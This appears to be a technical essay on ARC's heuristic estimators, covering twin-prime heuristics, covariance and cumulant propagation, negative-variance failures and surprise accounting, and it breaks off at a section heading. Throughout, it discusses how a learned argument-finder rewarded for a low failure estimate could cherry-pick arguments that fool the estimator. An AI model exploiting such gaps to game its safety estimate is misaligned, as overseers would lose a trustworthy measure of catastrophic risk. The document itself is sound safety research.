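# Learned search for heuristic arguments judged by a formally specified estimator

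## What a heuristic estimator is, and where learned search comes in

A heuristic argument is mathematical reasoning that changes a best guess about a quantity without proving its value. Number theorists use such arguments to guess how many primes of a given kind exist, and physicists use them to guess how a gas will spread through a room. A heuristic estimator is a fixed algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and any heuristic arguments about it, and returns a numerical estimate. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, introduced the idea in 2022. They want to predict how often a large neural network will do something disastrous, even if nobody has ever seen it do so.

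People can write heuristic arguments about prime numbers by hand, but nobody expects to do that for a network with a trillion parameters. ARC therefore plans to have people write only the estimator and use an optimiser to search for the arguments. Whether this works depends on the reasons for trusting the estimate, because some of the usual ones assume that nobody picked the arguments for their effect on the answer.

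### Guessing how many twin primes there are

Twin primes are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take them as their opening example. How many pairs $(x, x+2)$ with $x$ up to $N$ consist of two primes? By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. That goes for $x$, and it goes for $x+2$. The probability that both are prime at once is extraordinarily hard to calculate, so the argument simply multiplies:

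$$N \times \frac{1}{\ln N} \times \frac{1}{\ln N} = \frac{N}{\ln^2 N}$$

The multiplication is the only step that is not ordinary deduction. It rests on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. For averages, the default guess is $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the principle in a 2012 blog post under the name "basic heuristic".

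Known relations between $x$ and $x+2$ then change the estimate. A prime $x$ above 2 is odd, so $x+2$ is too, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime $x$ above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so $x+2$ is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which cuts the estimate by a quarter. The same reasoning for 5 cuts it by another sixteenth, and larger primes reduce it by less and less. Together, the known corrections raise $N/\ln^2 N$ by about 30%.

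All this fits on half a page. Proving that there are infinitely many twin primes is much harder, even with AI help. An interview by 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* ("Twin prime gap lowered to 186"), describes the progress as of September 2026. The statistician Weijie Su had used an OpenAI model to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on a record of 246 that had stood for twelve years. Su still called a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which requires a gap of 2, very far off.

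The same argument applied to consecutive numbers, $x$ and $x+1$, again gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. In fact, though nothing in the calculation indicates it, there is exactly one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Christiano and colleagues separate two kinds of doubt about a heuristic estimate. The first is chance. The heuristic estimate is about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but a count of zero or a few would not be surprising, and the actual count is four. The second is that the argument is defeasible, meaning that a further valid argument can overturn it. A probability of 1 from a heuristic argument removes only the doubt due to chance, so a further argument could still change the estimate.

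A new argument can change a heuristic estimate completely or only slightly, and Fermat's equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ gives examples of both. For $n = 3$, the basic heuristic gives probability 1 that a solution in positive whole numbers exists. But an identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful work shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one this way. Since no small solutions exist, the estimate drops from 1 to 0. For $n = 4$, the estimate starts at 2.8%. Checking one small case directly lowers it to 2.3%, and accounting for the fact that multiplying a solution through by a constant gives another lowers it to 1.4%. Fourth powers bunch towards the low end of the relevant range, which raises the estimate to 1.7%, and they leave only the remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. Fermat proved that no solution exists for $n = 4$, so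 the last two arguments, though valid, moved the estimate away from the truth.

The presumption also works on computer programs. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function with 256-bit outputs, and we can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If we treat the inputs to each internal operation as independent, each output has a $2^{-256}$ chance of being all zeros. Across all $2^{256}$ inputs, the chance of at least one all-zero output is then about $1 - 1/e$, or 63%.

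### An estimator beside a proof verifier

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof. It returns "true" or "false" if the proof is valid, and "no verdict" otherwise. A heuristic estimator, $G(X \mid \pi)$, takes a quantity $X$ and a heuristic argument $\pi$ and always returns a best guess for $X$. If $\pi$ is empty, it returns a default guess.

An estimator must also accept several arguments at once, because heuristic arguments can conflict. Alice may give a reason to think a claim is true while Bob gives a reason to think it is false. The estimator is a written rule for combining the two. A proof verifier doesn't need such a rule, because one valid proof settles the question.

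Let $X$ be the probability that a logic circuit outputs 1 on a random input. Suppose $\pi_1$ proves that the output is 1 exactly when $k$ intermediate values are all 1, where each value is 1 half the time and has no apparent connection to the others. Then $G(X \mid \pi_1)$ should be about $2^{-k}$. If $\pi_2$ proves that two of those values nearly always agree, $G(X \mid \pi_1, \pi_2)$ should be about twice as large. For $k = 20$, the estimate would rise from about one in a million to about one in 500,000.

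Bad estimators are easy to write, and Christiano and colleagues give an example. In their example, an argument is a proof that $X$ lies between two bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are complicated quantities, each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. A sensible guess for the chance that both equal 1 is a quarter, but the midpoint rule gives a half. It also gives a half for each of the other three combinations, so the four estimates add up to 2, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

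To rule out such behaviour they list six requirements:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- If someone can prove that $X$ is at least zero, some argument keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever else comes in.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
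- Without a reason to think $X$ and $Y$ related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of the estimates.

The fourth and sixth are informal, since "irrelevant" and "a reason" have no exact definition. In 2022 the three knew of no estimator that met all six. Their best candidate, which passes summary statistics through a computation step by step, sometimes returned a negative estimate for the square of a real number.

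### Who writes the rule and who finds the argument

There are three ways to divide the labour.

People can write everything by hand, as number theorists do. ARC has done this for one kind of neural network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a hand-written method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, a basic type of network) with random weights. The method estimates the average output from the weights, without running the network. It needs no argument $\pi$, because random weights contain no learned structure for an argument to describe. Trained networks do contain such structure, and the hand-written approach gets stuck on them because somebody has to find it.

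At the other extreme, the whole estimator can be learned. Christiano and colleagues grant that a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to write down what such a network would have learned. This also matters in practice, because the only reason to trust a fully learned estimator is its record on past questions. People already have that kind of record for the network under study, and they can learn little from it about very rare failures or inputs unlike any in the test set.

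The hybrid keeps a hand-written estimator and learns only the argument-finder, which is the search, gradient descent or AI agent that produces $\pi$. Optimisation then changes the arguments but not the rule that turns them into a number. This separation is less clear than it sounds, since ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, calls it "very loosely correct" to describe the plan as training a second model that is honest by construction.

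The case for the hybrid starts with how much a good argument can reduce the number of samples needed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding such an output by drawing random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ samples. If an argument shows that the conditions are independent, the estimator can multiply their three probabilities, which take only about three million samples to estimate.

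A person could follow that argument, but ARC expects that arguments about real networks may be as long as the networks themselves and just as unreadable. Such arguments would not help people understand what a model is doing, which is the usual aim of interpretability research, but an algorithm might still be able to use them.

Formal proof already works this way. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it a day later. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper, and nobody had to read all of it. But proof is a very demanding standard, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that even simple properties of very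 small networks always have proofs. Formal heuristic arguments would be machine-readable, like proofs, and open to revision, like a researcher's account of what a network is doing.

It is still an open question whether a search could find these explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about becoming executive director, Paul Christiano argues by comparison with mathematics that it might. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of curious phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviours, so perhaps it can also find the explanations, if someone knows how to set up the search. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for every computational phenomenon, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself at "less than 50-50". The history of mathematics seems rather weak support here, because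 a developer with a model to release can't set aside whatever resists explanation, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that mathematicians can.

### From the 2022 paper to the 2026 pipeline

The 2022 paper called for an estimator but said little about search, which had become part of the plan by December 2023. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, proposed searching for an argument that explains why a model does well on trusted data, then checking whether the same argument accounts for its success on a new input. Later, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* divided the work into formalising heuristic arguments and finding them. It also listed cherry-picking as a separate problem, since the way a search finds arguments must not bias the estimate.

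In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle (MSP). This is the conjecture that, given a good argument, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it means that the estimator deduces its answer from the model's structure and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles sampled behaviour. One version of the principle includes the search for the argument. In that version, an argument-finder observes training as it happens and builds up $\pi$ as the network takes shape, using at most a constant multiple of the computing time that training uses.

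The result on random networks followed in May 2026. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the post that announced it, compares the project to a proof by induction. Networks at initialisation are part of the base case, and the step to trained networks should be much harder. The paper suggests that an estimator for trained networks will probably need access to the training trajectory.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a pipeline in which software would detect structure as it forms in a model during training, then turn that structure into arguments for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would use these arguments to estimate something like the probability of catastrophic failure, and training would push the model to lower that estimate. Most of this pipeline does not exist yet. The post says ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning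 structure into arguments. Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Seven reasons to trust an estimate

Someone might rely on such a pipeline for any of the following reasons. They are logically separate, and a learned argument-finder challenges some more than others.

1. The rule is fixed and open to inspection. People wrote $G$, so they can read it and prove theorems about it, however opaque $\pi$ may be.
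2. The same arguments give the same answer. Some mechanistic estimators choose at random which parts of a computation to examine closely, so repeating a result exactly may also require the same random seed.
3. The estimates are coherent, in the sense of the six requirements.
4. The argument's origin does not matter. This is true of proofs. Christiano and colleagues deny it for heuristic arguments, because a person or a search can select valid arguments for the direction in which they push.
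5. Further arguments never hurt. The three considered this as a seventh requirement and left it out, since they expect even the best estimator to violate it. The fourth-power case of Fermat's equation shows how that can happen with nobody trying to mislead.
6. Accuracy holds on average. For a trained network, the MSP offers an error no worse than sampling's when averaged over the random choices made in training. ARC leans on this average when it says that an estimator need not be able to verify the arguments it receives.
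7. Accuracy holds for a model optimised against the estimate. The last step of the pipeline needs this, and the MSP does not obviously provide it. The principle fixes the estimator, then takes any training procedure, then promises an argument-finder suited to that procedure. When training works by lowering the estimate, the procedure already depends on what the argument-finder reports, so neither can come first.

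## Choosing the estimator and the form its arguments take

Nobody has a universal heuristic estimator yet, so a search for arguments has to start from a specialised one. Whoever writes that estimator also chooses the format of its arguments, which limits what a search can find. The simplest estimators with a definite format work on circuits, which break a computation into small steps. They differ mainly in how much information they carry from one step to the next.

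### A circuit whose parts are related

In a Boolean circuit, every wire carries a 0 or a 1 and every gate combines two earlier wires. Christiano and colleagues ask how likely the last wire is to carry a 1 when the inputs are fair coin flips. The crudest estimator treats each gate's two inputs as independent. If those inputs are 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it estimates that an AND gate outputs 1 with probability $pq$, an OR gate with probability $1-(1-p)(1-q)$, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$.

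Their example has three inputs, and its last gate is the XOR of two AND gates that share an input. One wiring that reproduces their numbers is

$$A = (z_1 \text{ or } z_2) \text{ and } (z_1 \text{ xor } z_3), \qquad B = (z_2 \text{ or } z_3) \text{ and } (z_1 \text{ xor } z_3),$$

with output $A \text{ xor } B$. The OR gates get 3/4 and the shared XOR gate gets 1/2, so $A$ and $B$ each get 3/8, which happens to be exactly right. For the last gate the estimator computes

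$$\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8}+\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{8}=\tfrac{30}{64}.$$

The true value is 16/64, because only two of the eight inputs, (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), produce a 1. $A$ and $B$ agree more often than independent gates would.

Correcting the estimate takes one more fact, the probability that $A$ and $B$ are both 1. This happens on two of the eight inputs, so the probability is 16/64, whereas independence gives 9/64. The chance that they differ is then $\frac38+\frac38-2\cdot\frac{16}{64}=\frac{16}{64}$. An argument could therefore be as short as "track $A$ together with $B$", as long as the estimator has a rule for working out how they behave jointly.

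### Means and covariances

Christiano and colleagues give such rules for arithmetic circuits, whose wires carry real numbers and whose gates add or multiply. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Mean propagation stores one number per wire, an estimate $\mu$ of its average. A sum gate adds the two averages, which is exact. A product gate multiplies them, which relies on the presumption of independence. The estimator passes through the circuit once, so its running time is proportional to the number of gates. It can be wrong even on very small circuits. If $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, it returns $0 \times 0 = 0$ for $z^2$, although the average of $z^2$ is 1.

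Covariance propagation also stores an estimate $\sigma_{ij}$ of the covariance of every pair of wires, which measures how far two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together. A wire's covariance with itself is its variance. When the estimator reaches a new wire $x_k$, it computes the mean of $x_k$ and its covariance with every earlier wire $x_\ell$:

$$x_k = x_i + x_j:\quad \mu_k=\mu_i+\mu_j,\qquad \sigma_{k\ell}=\sigma_{i\ell}+\sigma_{j\ell}$$

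$$x_k = x_i x_j:\quad \mu_k=\mu_i\mu_j+\sigma_{ij},\qquad \sigma_{k\ell}=\mu_j\sigma_{i\ell}+\mu_i\sigma_{j\ell}$$

The variance of the new wire needs its own rule. For a sum it is $\sigma_{ii}+2\sigma_{ij}+\sigma_{jj}$, and for a product it is

$$\sigma_{kk}=\sigma_{ii}\sigma_{jj}+\sigma_{ij}^2+2\sigma_{ij}\mu_i\mu_j+\sigma_{ii}\mu_j^2+\sigma_{jj}\mu_i^2.$$

The mean of a product is now exact if the stored means and covariances are exact. The estimator can't compute the product's covariance with a third wire exactly, because that depends on how all three wires vary together, and it stores covariances only for pairs. The rule therefore estimates this covariance by treating the wires as jointly Gaussian. Of all distributions with the given means and covariances, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so roughly speaking it adds the least extra information.

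For example, take $(1+z_2)(z_1+z_2)$. The two factors have means 1 and 0, so mean propagation returns 0. Covariance propagation starts from the variance of $z_2$, which is 1, and uses it to compute the covariance of $1+z_2$ with $z_2$ and then with $z_1+z_2$, both of which are 1. Adding the second covariance to the product of the means gives the correct estimate, $1\times 0+1=1$.

The running time of covariance propagation grows with the number of pairs of wires, which is about $n^2$ for a circuit with $n$ gates. On small random circuits and shallow neural networks, Christiano and colleagues often found its results much more reasonable than those of mean propagation. They could not state this as a theorem, and they note that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all.

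### An argument as a list of pairs

Sparse covariance propagation is the first of these algorithms that takes an argument $\pi$ as input. The argument is a list of pairs of wires. The estimator follows the rules above, but it computes covariances only for the listed pairs and treats all others as zero. Given several arguments, it merges their lists. An empty list gives mean propagation, and a list of every pair gives covariance propagation. The running time is proportional to the number of gates plus the number of listed pairs.

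Tracking only some covariances can save a lot of computation if most covariances are small. For example, finding the variance of every output of two successive linear layers of $m$ neurons each takes about $m^3$ steps with ordinary matrix multiplication, while tracking only about $m$ pairs of neurons takes about $m^2$. This shortcut works well when each neuron covaries mainly with its neighbours.

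But a useful list can be hard to find. In the example $(1+z_2)(z_1+z_2)$, the argument needs three pairs: $z_2$ with itself, $1+z_2$ with $z_2$, and $1+z_2$ with $z_1+z_2$. The estimate is 1 with all three pairs, but if any one is missing it is 0, the same as with an empty list. A search that adds one pair at a time, and keeps it only if the estimate changes, would never keep a first pair.

### Relations among three or more quantities

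Variables can be related even when every pair of them is independent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips with values $+1$ and $-1$, and let $Z=XY$. Any two of the three are independent, so every pairwise covariance is zero, yet $XYZ$ always equals 1.

Cumulants measure relations like this one. The cumulant $\kappa$ of a group of quantities is the part of their relationship that remains after accounting for all relationships within smaller groups. For one quantity it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three it is the average product of their deviations from their means $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$,

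$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big],$$

which is 1 for the coins. In general, the average of a product is a sum over every way of splitting its factors into groups, where each split contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. Gaussian variables have no cumulants above the second order. Covariance propagation's Gaussian assumption is therefore the same as setting all higher cumulants to zero.

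Cumulant propagation lets $\pi$ list triples, quadruples and larger groups as well as pairs, and again sets everything unlisted to zero. Sums work as before. For a product wire $x_a x_b$ together with a group $R$ of other wires, the rule is

$$\kappa(x_a x_b, R)=\kappa(x_a,x_b,R)+\sum_{S,\,T}\kappa(x_a,S)\,\kappa(x_b,T),$$

where the sum runs over every way of dividing $R$ into two parts $S$ and $T$, either of which may be empty.

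Suppose a circuit computes $p=z_1z_2$ and later computes the same product again as $q=z_1z_2$. The average of $pq$ is the average of $z_1^2z_2^2$, which is 1. Covariance propagation gives $\mathrm{Cov}(q,p)=0$, because the product rule multiplies each covariance by the mean of $z_1$ or $z_2$, and both means are zero. It therefore estimates the average of $pq$ as 0. No list of pairs can improve this estimate, but adding the triple $(p,z_1,z_2)$ corrects it, because the rule then gives $\kappa(p,z_1,z_2)=\mathrm{Var}(z_1)\mathrm{Var}(z_2)=1$ and hence $\kappa(q,p)=1$.

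With some bookkeeping, the running time grows roughly as the square of the length of the list. A list of every group of $k$ wires would have about $n^k$ entries. For large groups, a well-chosen list can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

### The same rules in a neural network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies these rules one layer at a time. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ turns the means $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$, both exactly. The approximation happens at the activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

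The estimator treats each neuron's input as Gaussian and averages the activation function over it. For ReLU and an input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the average as

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of falling below a given value. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1 this is about 0.40, whereas applying ReLU to the mean alone would give 0.

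The covariance of two ReLU outputs has no such simple formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* approximates it with the leading term of an infinite series, which multiplies the covariance of the two neurons' inputs by each neuron's probability of being active. This approximation is accurate for two different neurons in a wide layer, whose covariance is small, but inaccurate for a neuron's covariance with itself, so the algorithm computes variances separately. When ARC's researchers removed that adjustment and its counterpart for odd orders, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider. Any estimator meant for trained networks presumably needs similar care.

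The number of steps rises steeply with the highest order of cumulant tracked. For a layer of $n$ neurons, means take about $n^2$ steps and covariances about $n^3$, and each further order multiplies the number by $n$. At width 256, that is about 66,000 steps for means, 17 million for covariances and 4.3 billion for third-order cumulants. Storing the cumulants more compactly removes one factor of $n$ from the third order upwards. These algorithms track every cumulant up to the chosen order, and they give accurate estimates on wide random networks without taking a $\pi$ as input.

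### What a coherent estimator should do

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a heuristic estimator should behave with a sum of digits. Let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Without further information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate of $Y$ is 90. A proof that the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next one is 4 lowers it back to 90. Given proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate is exactly 78.

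Each proof changes only one term. Of the six requirements from 2022, linearity and respect for proofs matter most for the propagation algorithms. Linearity means that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs means that a proof that a quantity is at least zero can keep its estimate from going negative. The requirement about constants covers only numbers written out in full, so $G(2\cdot2\mid\pi)$ need not be 4 unless $\pi$ includes the multiplication.

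The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Linearity and respect for proofs together imply that if someone can prove two quantities are equal, some argument forces their estimates to be equal.

The digit sum also indicates how such an estimator should treat test results. Wu considers a circuit with $n$ yes-or-no inputs and an argument that evaluates it on 100 of the $2^n$ input combinations. If $n=20$ and all 100 outputs are 1, random sampling would suggest that the circuit nearly always outputs 1. The estimator Wu has in mind changes its guess from 0.5 to 1 for those 100 combinations and keeps 0.5 for the other million or so, so its estimate of the average output rises only to about 0.50005. An argument-finder therefore gains almost nothing by submitting a list of examples and has to identify structure in the circuit instead.

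### Squares with negative averages

Cumulant propagation meets every condition on Christiano and colleagues' list except respect for proofs. The format ensures that repetition and order don't matter, because merging two lists gives the same result however often or in whatever order their entries appear. But the estimator fails to respect proofs because it can return a negative average for the square of a real number, which is provably never negative.

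Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The argument lists the pairs $(X,Y)$ and $(Y,Z)$, each with covariance 0.9, and leaves out $(X,Z)$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2]=1+4+1-3.6-3.6+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=-1.2+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

The estimator sets the missing covariance to zero and returns $-1.2$. Zero is impossible because the other two covariances are both 0.9, which forces the third to be at least 0.62.

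A good repair in this case is to fill the gap with the highest-entropy guess, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)=0.81$, which changes the estimate to $-1.2+1.62=0.42$. With that guess, the estimated average of the square of every polynomial in $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ is nonnegative.

The problem gets worse as a chain gets longer. Take $m$ quantities with variance 1, each having covariance 0.9 with the next, and add them up with alternating signs. If the argument lists only neighbouring pairs, the estimated variance of the sum is $1.8-0.8m$, which is $-2.2$ for five quantities and $-78.2$ for a hundred. Setting the missing covariances to $0.9^k$ for quantities $k$ places apart gives about $1$ for five, and an algorithm can compute this estimate in time proportional to the length of the chain.

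Missing higher cumulants are harder to fill in. Suppose $X$ has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are zero, and the sixth is untracked. Setting the sixth to zero gives an estimate of $-9{,}085$ for $\mathbb{E}[(100X-X^3)^2]$, which cannot be negative. (The 2022 paper prints $-8{,}485$ because it uses 100 for the average of $X^4$, but these cumulants give 103.) No distribution with the known cumulants has the highest entropy, so the earlier method offers no replacement for the zero. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no general way to fill in missing higher-order terms without an exponential slowdown.

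The three reject replacing every negative estimate of a square with zero, because this discards everything the calculation found and leaves an implausible answer, the lowest value a square can have. A simple version of this replacement also breaks linearity.

Any fast estimator will have some trouble of this kind. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), proves that no polynomial-time estimator can combine linearity, respect for proofs and estimated probabilities that always stay between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. Hardly any theorist believes that P = PP, which would mean that a computer can quickly decide whether most inputs make a given circuit output 1. ARC's matching sampling principle avoids the conflict by requiring a low average error instead of coherence.

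For a learned argument-finder, the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ is more worrying than the theorem. The negative square arises only when the estimator tracks some of the covariances among them but not all, and in the hybrid design the search chooses which pairs to list. A person who sees a variance of $-1.2$ will suspect a mistake, but a search rewarded for a low estimate would keep the list that produced it.

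### Alternating exact steps with simplifications

These algorithms share a pattern that Wu calls a deduction-projection estimator. A deduction step carries out part of the computation exactly. A projection step then replaces the result with something simpler, so that the description does not grow too large. Without the projection steps, the answer would be exact but would usually take far too much computation.

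In covariance propagation, the simpler description is a Gaussian. The true distribution is no longer Gaussian after each layer, so the estimator replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, which is also the closest Gaussian in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Cumulant propagation beyond the second order fits this pattern less well, because truncated cumulants may not describe any real distribution. This is also why it can produce negative estimates of squares.

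Most of the design work goes into deciding what a projection should keep. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* studies averages over $x$ of a product of many random factors, such as the probability that a random point satisfies $k$ random constraints at once. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the partial product after each one. It keeps the components that will matter most, on average, once the remaining factors are multiplied in. The distribution of those factors is known in advance, so these components can be found with linear algebra.

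Researchers outside ARC have also worked on the projection. Cipo's *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks* describes an entry to ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants estimate the average activation of every neuron in a network 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide. The entry starts from ARC's cumulant propagation and modifies its projection step.

The later layers of a trained network are not random draws from a known distribution. What matters for them depends on what the network has learned, so the projection step needs that information, and $\pi$ seems the natural place to supply it. Wu gives two accounts of where arguments fit. In the first, a specialised estimator has no arguments, because its designer has built the insights in. In the second, the argument is the choice of simpler description and of how to project onto it. Wu thinks the question hardly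 matters once the algorithm is concrete, but it matters a good deal for a hybrid design, where a person supplies whatever is built in and an optimiser supplies $\pi$.

### What the format decides for a search

The format limits which arguments a search can express. For example, a list needs at least one triple to express that $p$ and $q$ are the same product, because pairs alone cannot. A formal proof that $p=q$ takes one line, but none of the propagation algorithms can use it. Richer formats also enlarge the search space. A network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has 1,024 hidden neurons, which form about 525,000 pairs and 179 million triples, counting those in which a neuron repeats, and an argument can be any subset of these.

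The format also determines whether gradient descent can search for arguments. ARC's estimates for random networks are differentiable in the network's weights, so gradient descent can change the network to change the estimate. But a pair is either on the argument's list or off it, so there is no gradient to follow when choosing which pairs to include.

One could give each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its covariance by that weight. In the example $(1+z_2)(z_1+z_2)$, the estimate then equals $w_1w_2w_3$, the product of the weights on the three necessary pairs. The gradient is zero at $w_1=w_2=w_3=0$, so gradient descent starting from the empty list stays there. If each weight started at one half, gradient descent could reach the right answer. But the estimator's author would then have to say what a fractionally weighted covariance means and whether the final list may contain any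 fractional weights.

Other formats are already continuous. Wu suggests replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians, or with a sum of independent features, each a direction in a layer's activation space. Gradient descent could adjust the mixture's centres and the features' directions directly, because both consist of real numbers.

Finally, the format determines how much computation each attempt takes, and a search may make many attempts. Suppose a circuit has a million gates and an argument has a million entries. Ignoring constant factors, sparse covariance propagation needs about two million steps to evaluate the argument, while cumulant propagation may need about a trillion. Trying 10,000 such arguments would take about $2\times10^{10}$ steps with the first and $10^{16}$ with the second.

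## Choosing the score that the search improves

A heuristic estimator computes what an argument implies, not how good the argument is, so an argument-finder needs a separate score to improve. For example, sparse covariance propagation returns one number for a list of ten pairs and another for a list of ten thousand, but the two numbers don't show which list is better. The estimate itself can't serve as this score, because a search rewarded for a low estimate of failure would favor any argument that lowers that estimate. ARC has proposed scoring an argument by the surprise it removes, by how well it models a network's activations, or by how accurate it makes the estimator compared with random sampling.

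### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* starts from the idea that a good explanation makes a fact less surprising without relying on too many coincidences of its own. It adds the two together:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the argument} + \text{surprise of the fact, given the argument}.$$

Both terms are in bits, where an event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The surprise of the argument is roughly the number of free choices in it, or the number of times something in it worked out for no apparent reason. The sum resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which compares statistical models by adding a penalty for parameters to a measure of fit.

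ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and two halves. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates that reads all eight inputs, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on every input anyone tries. There are 256 possible inputs, so with no argument at all the fact carries 256 bits. Better arguments bring the total down:

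| Argument | Bits in the argument | Bits left in the fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND faces an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR leaves $256\log_2(4/3)$ bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit because it could have been an AND.

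The pattern of NOT gates concerns 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves of the circuit. At the inputs, one half has a NOT exactly where the other has none, and in later layers the two halves match. Corresponding signals therefore tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half at each layer of gates, reaching −0.125 at the final OR. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125, which is barely enough to offset the 15 bits.

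Finally, every AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other. By De Morgan's laws, one half then computes the negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true. Seven more bits remove all the remaining surprise.

ARC suggests checking whether a better argument could exist by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the fact. A random circuit of this shape would have the whole pattern about once in $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million, attempts. Here the circuit's designer chose one half at random and deliberately copied it in negated form, which explains the match. But if somebody had found an always-TRUE circuit after trying only a thousand random ones, which is about 10 bits of selection, a 23-bit argument would suggest that one with a lower total was still missing.

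This score also gives sensible results for lookup tables. An argument that lists all 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so its total is the same as with no argument. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a table may be the best explanation. If the network generalises, an argument based on how it generalises should have a lower total.

ARC plans to start with a generic argument that has adjustable parameters, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of connections, and to lower the total surprise by gradient descent. The circuit shows why this could be hard. Suppose a search has already accounted for the final OR and notes the pairs of connections one at a time, from the inputs towards the output. Each note adds a bit to the total and none helps until the last, so the total climbs from 107.25 to 121.25 before it drops to 107.17. Further progress is easier, since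 noting just the AND–OR pair nearest the output lowers the total to about 94.

ARC describes surprise accounting as informal, with many details missing. One missing detail is how many bits to assign to each part of an explanation. Noticing the OR counts as one bit only if AND was the only alternative and equally likely, and the idea of comparing the two halves counts as zero bits. In a circuit this small, a few uncounted bits make no difference, but a search through millions of possible patterns would tend to find the ones that had been assigned too few bits.

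### Modelling the activations

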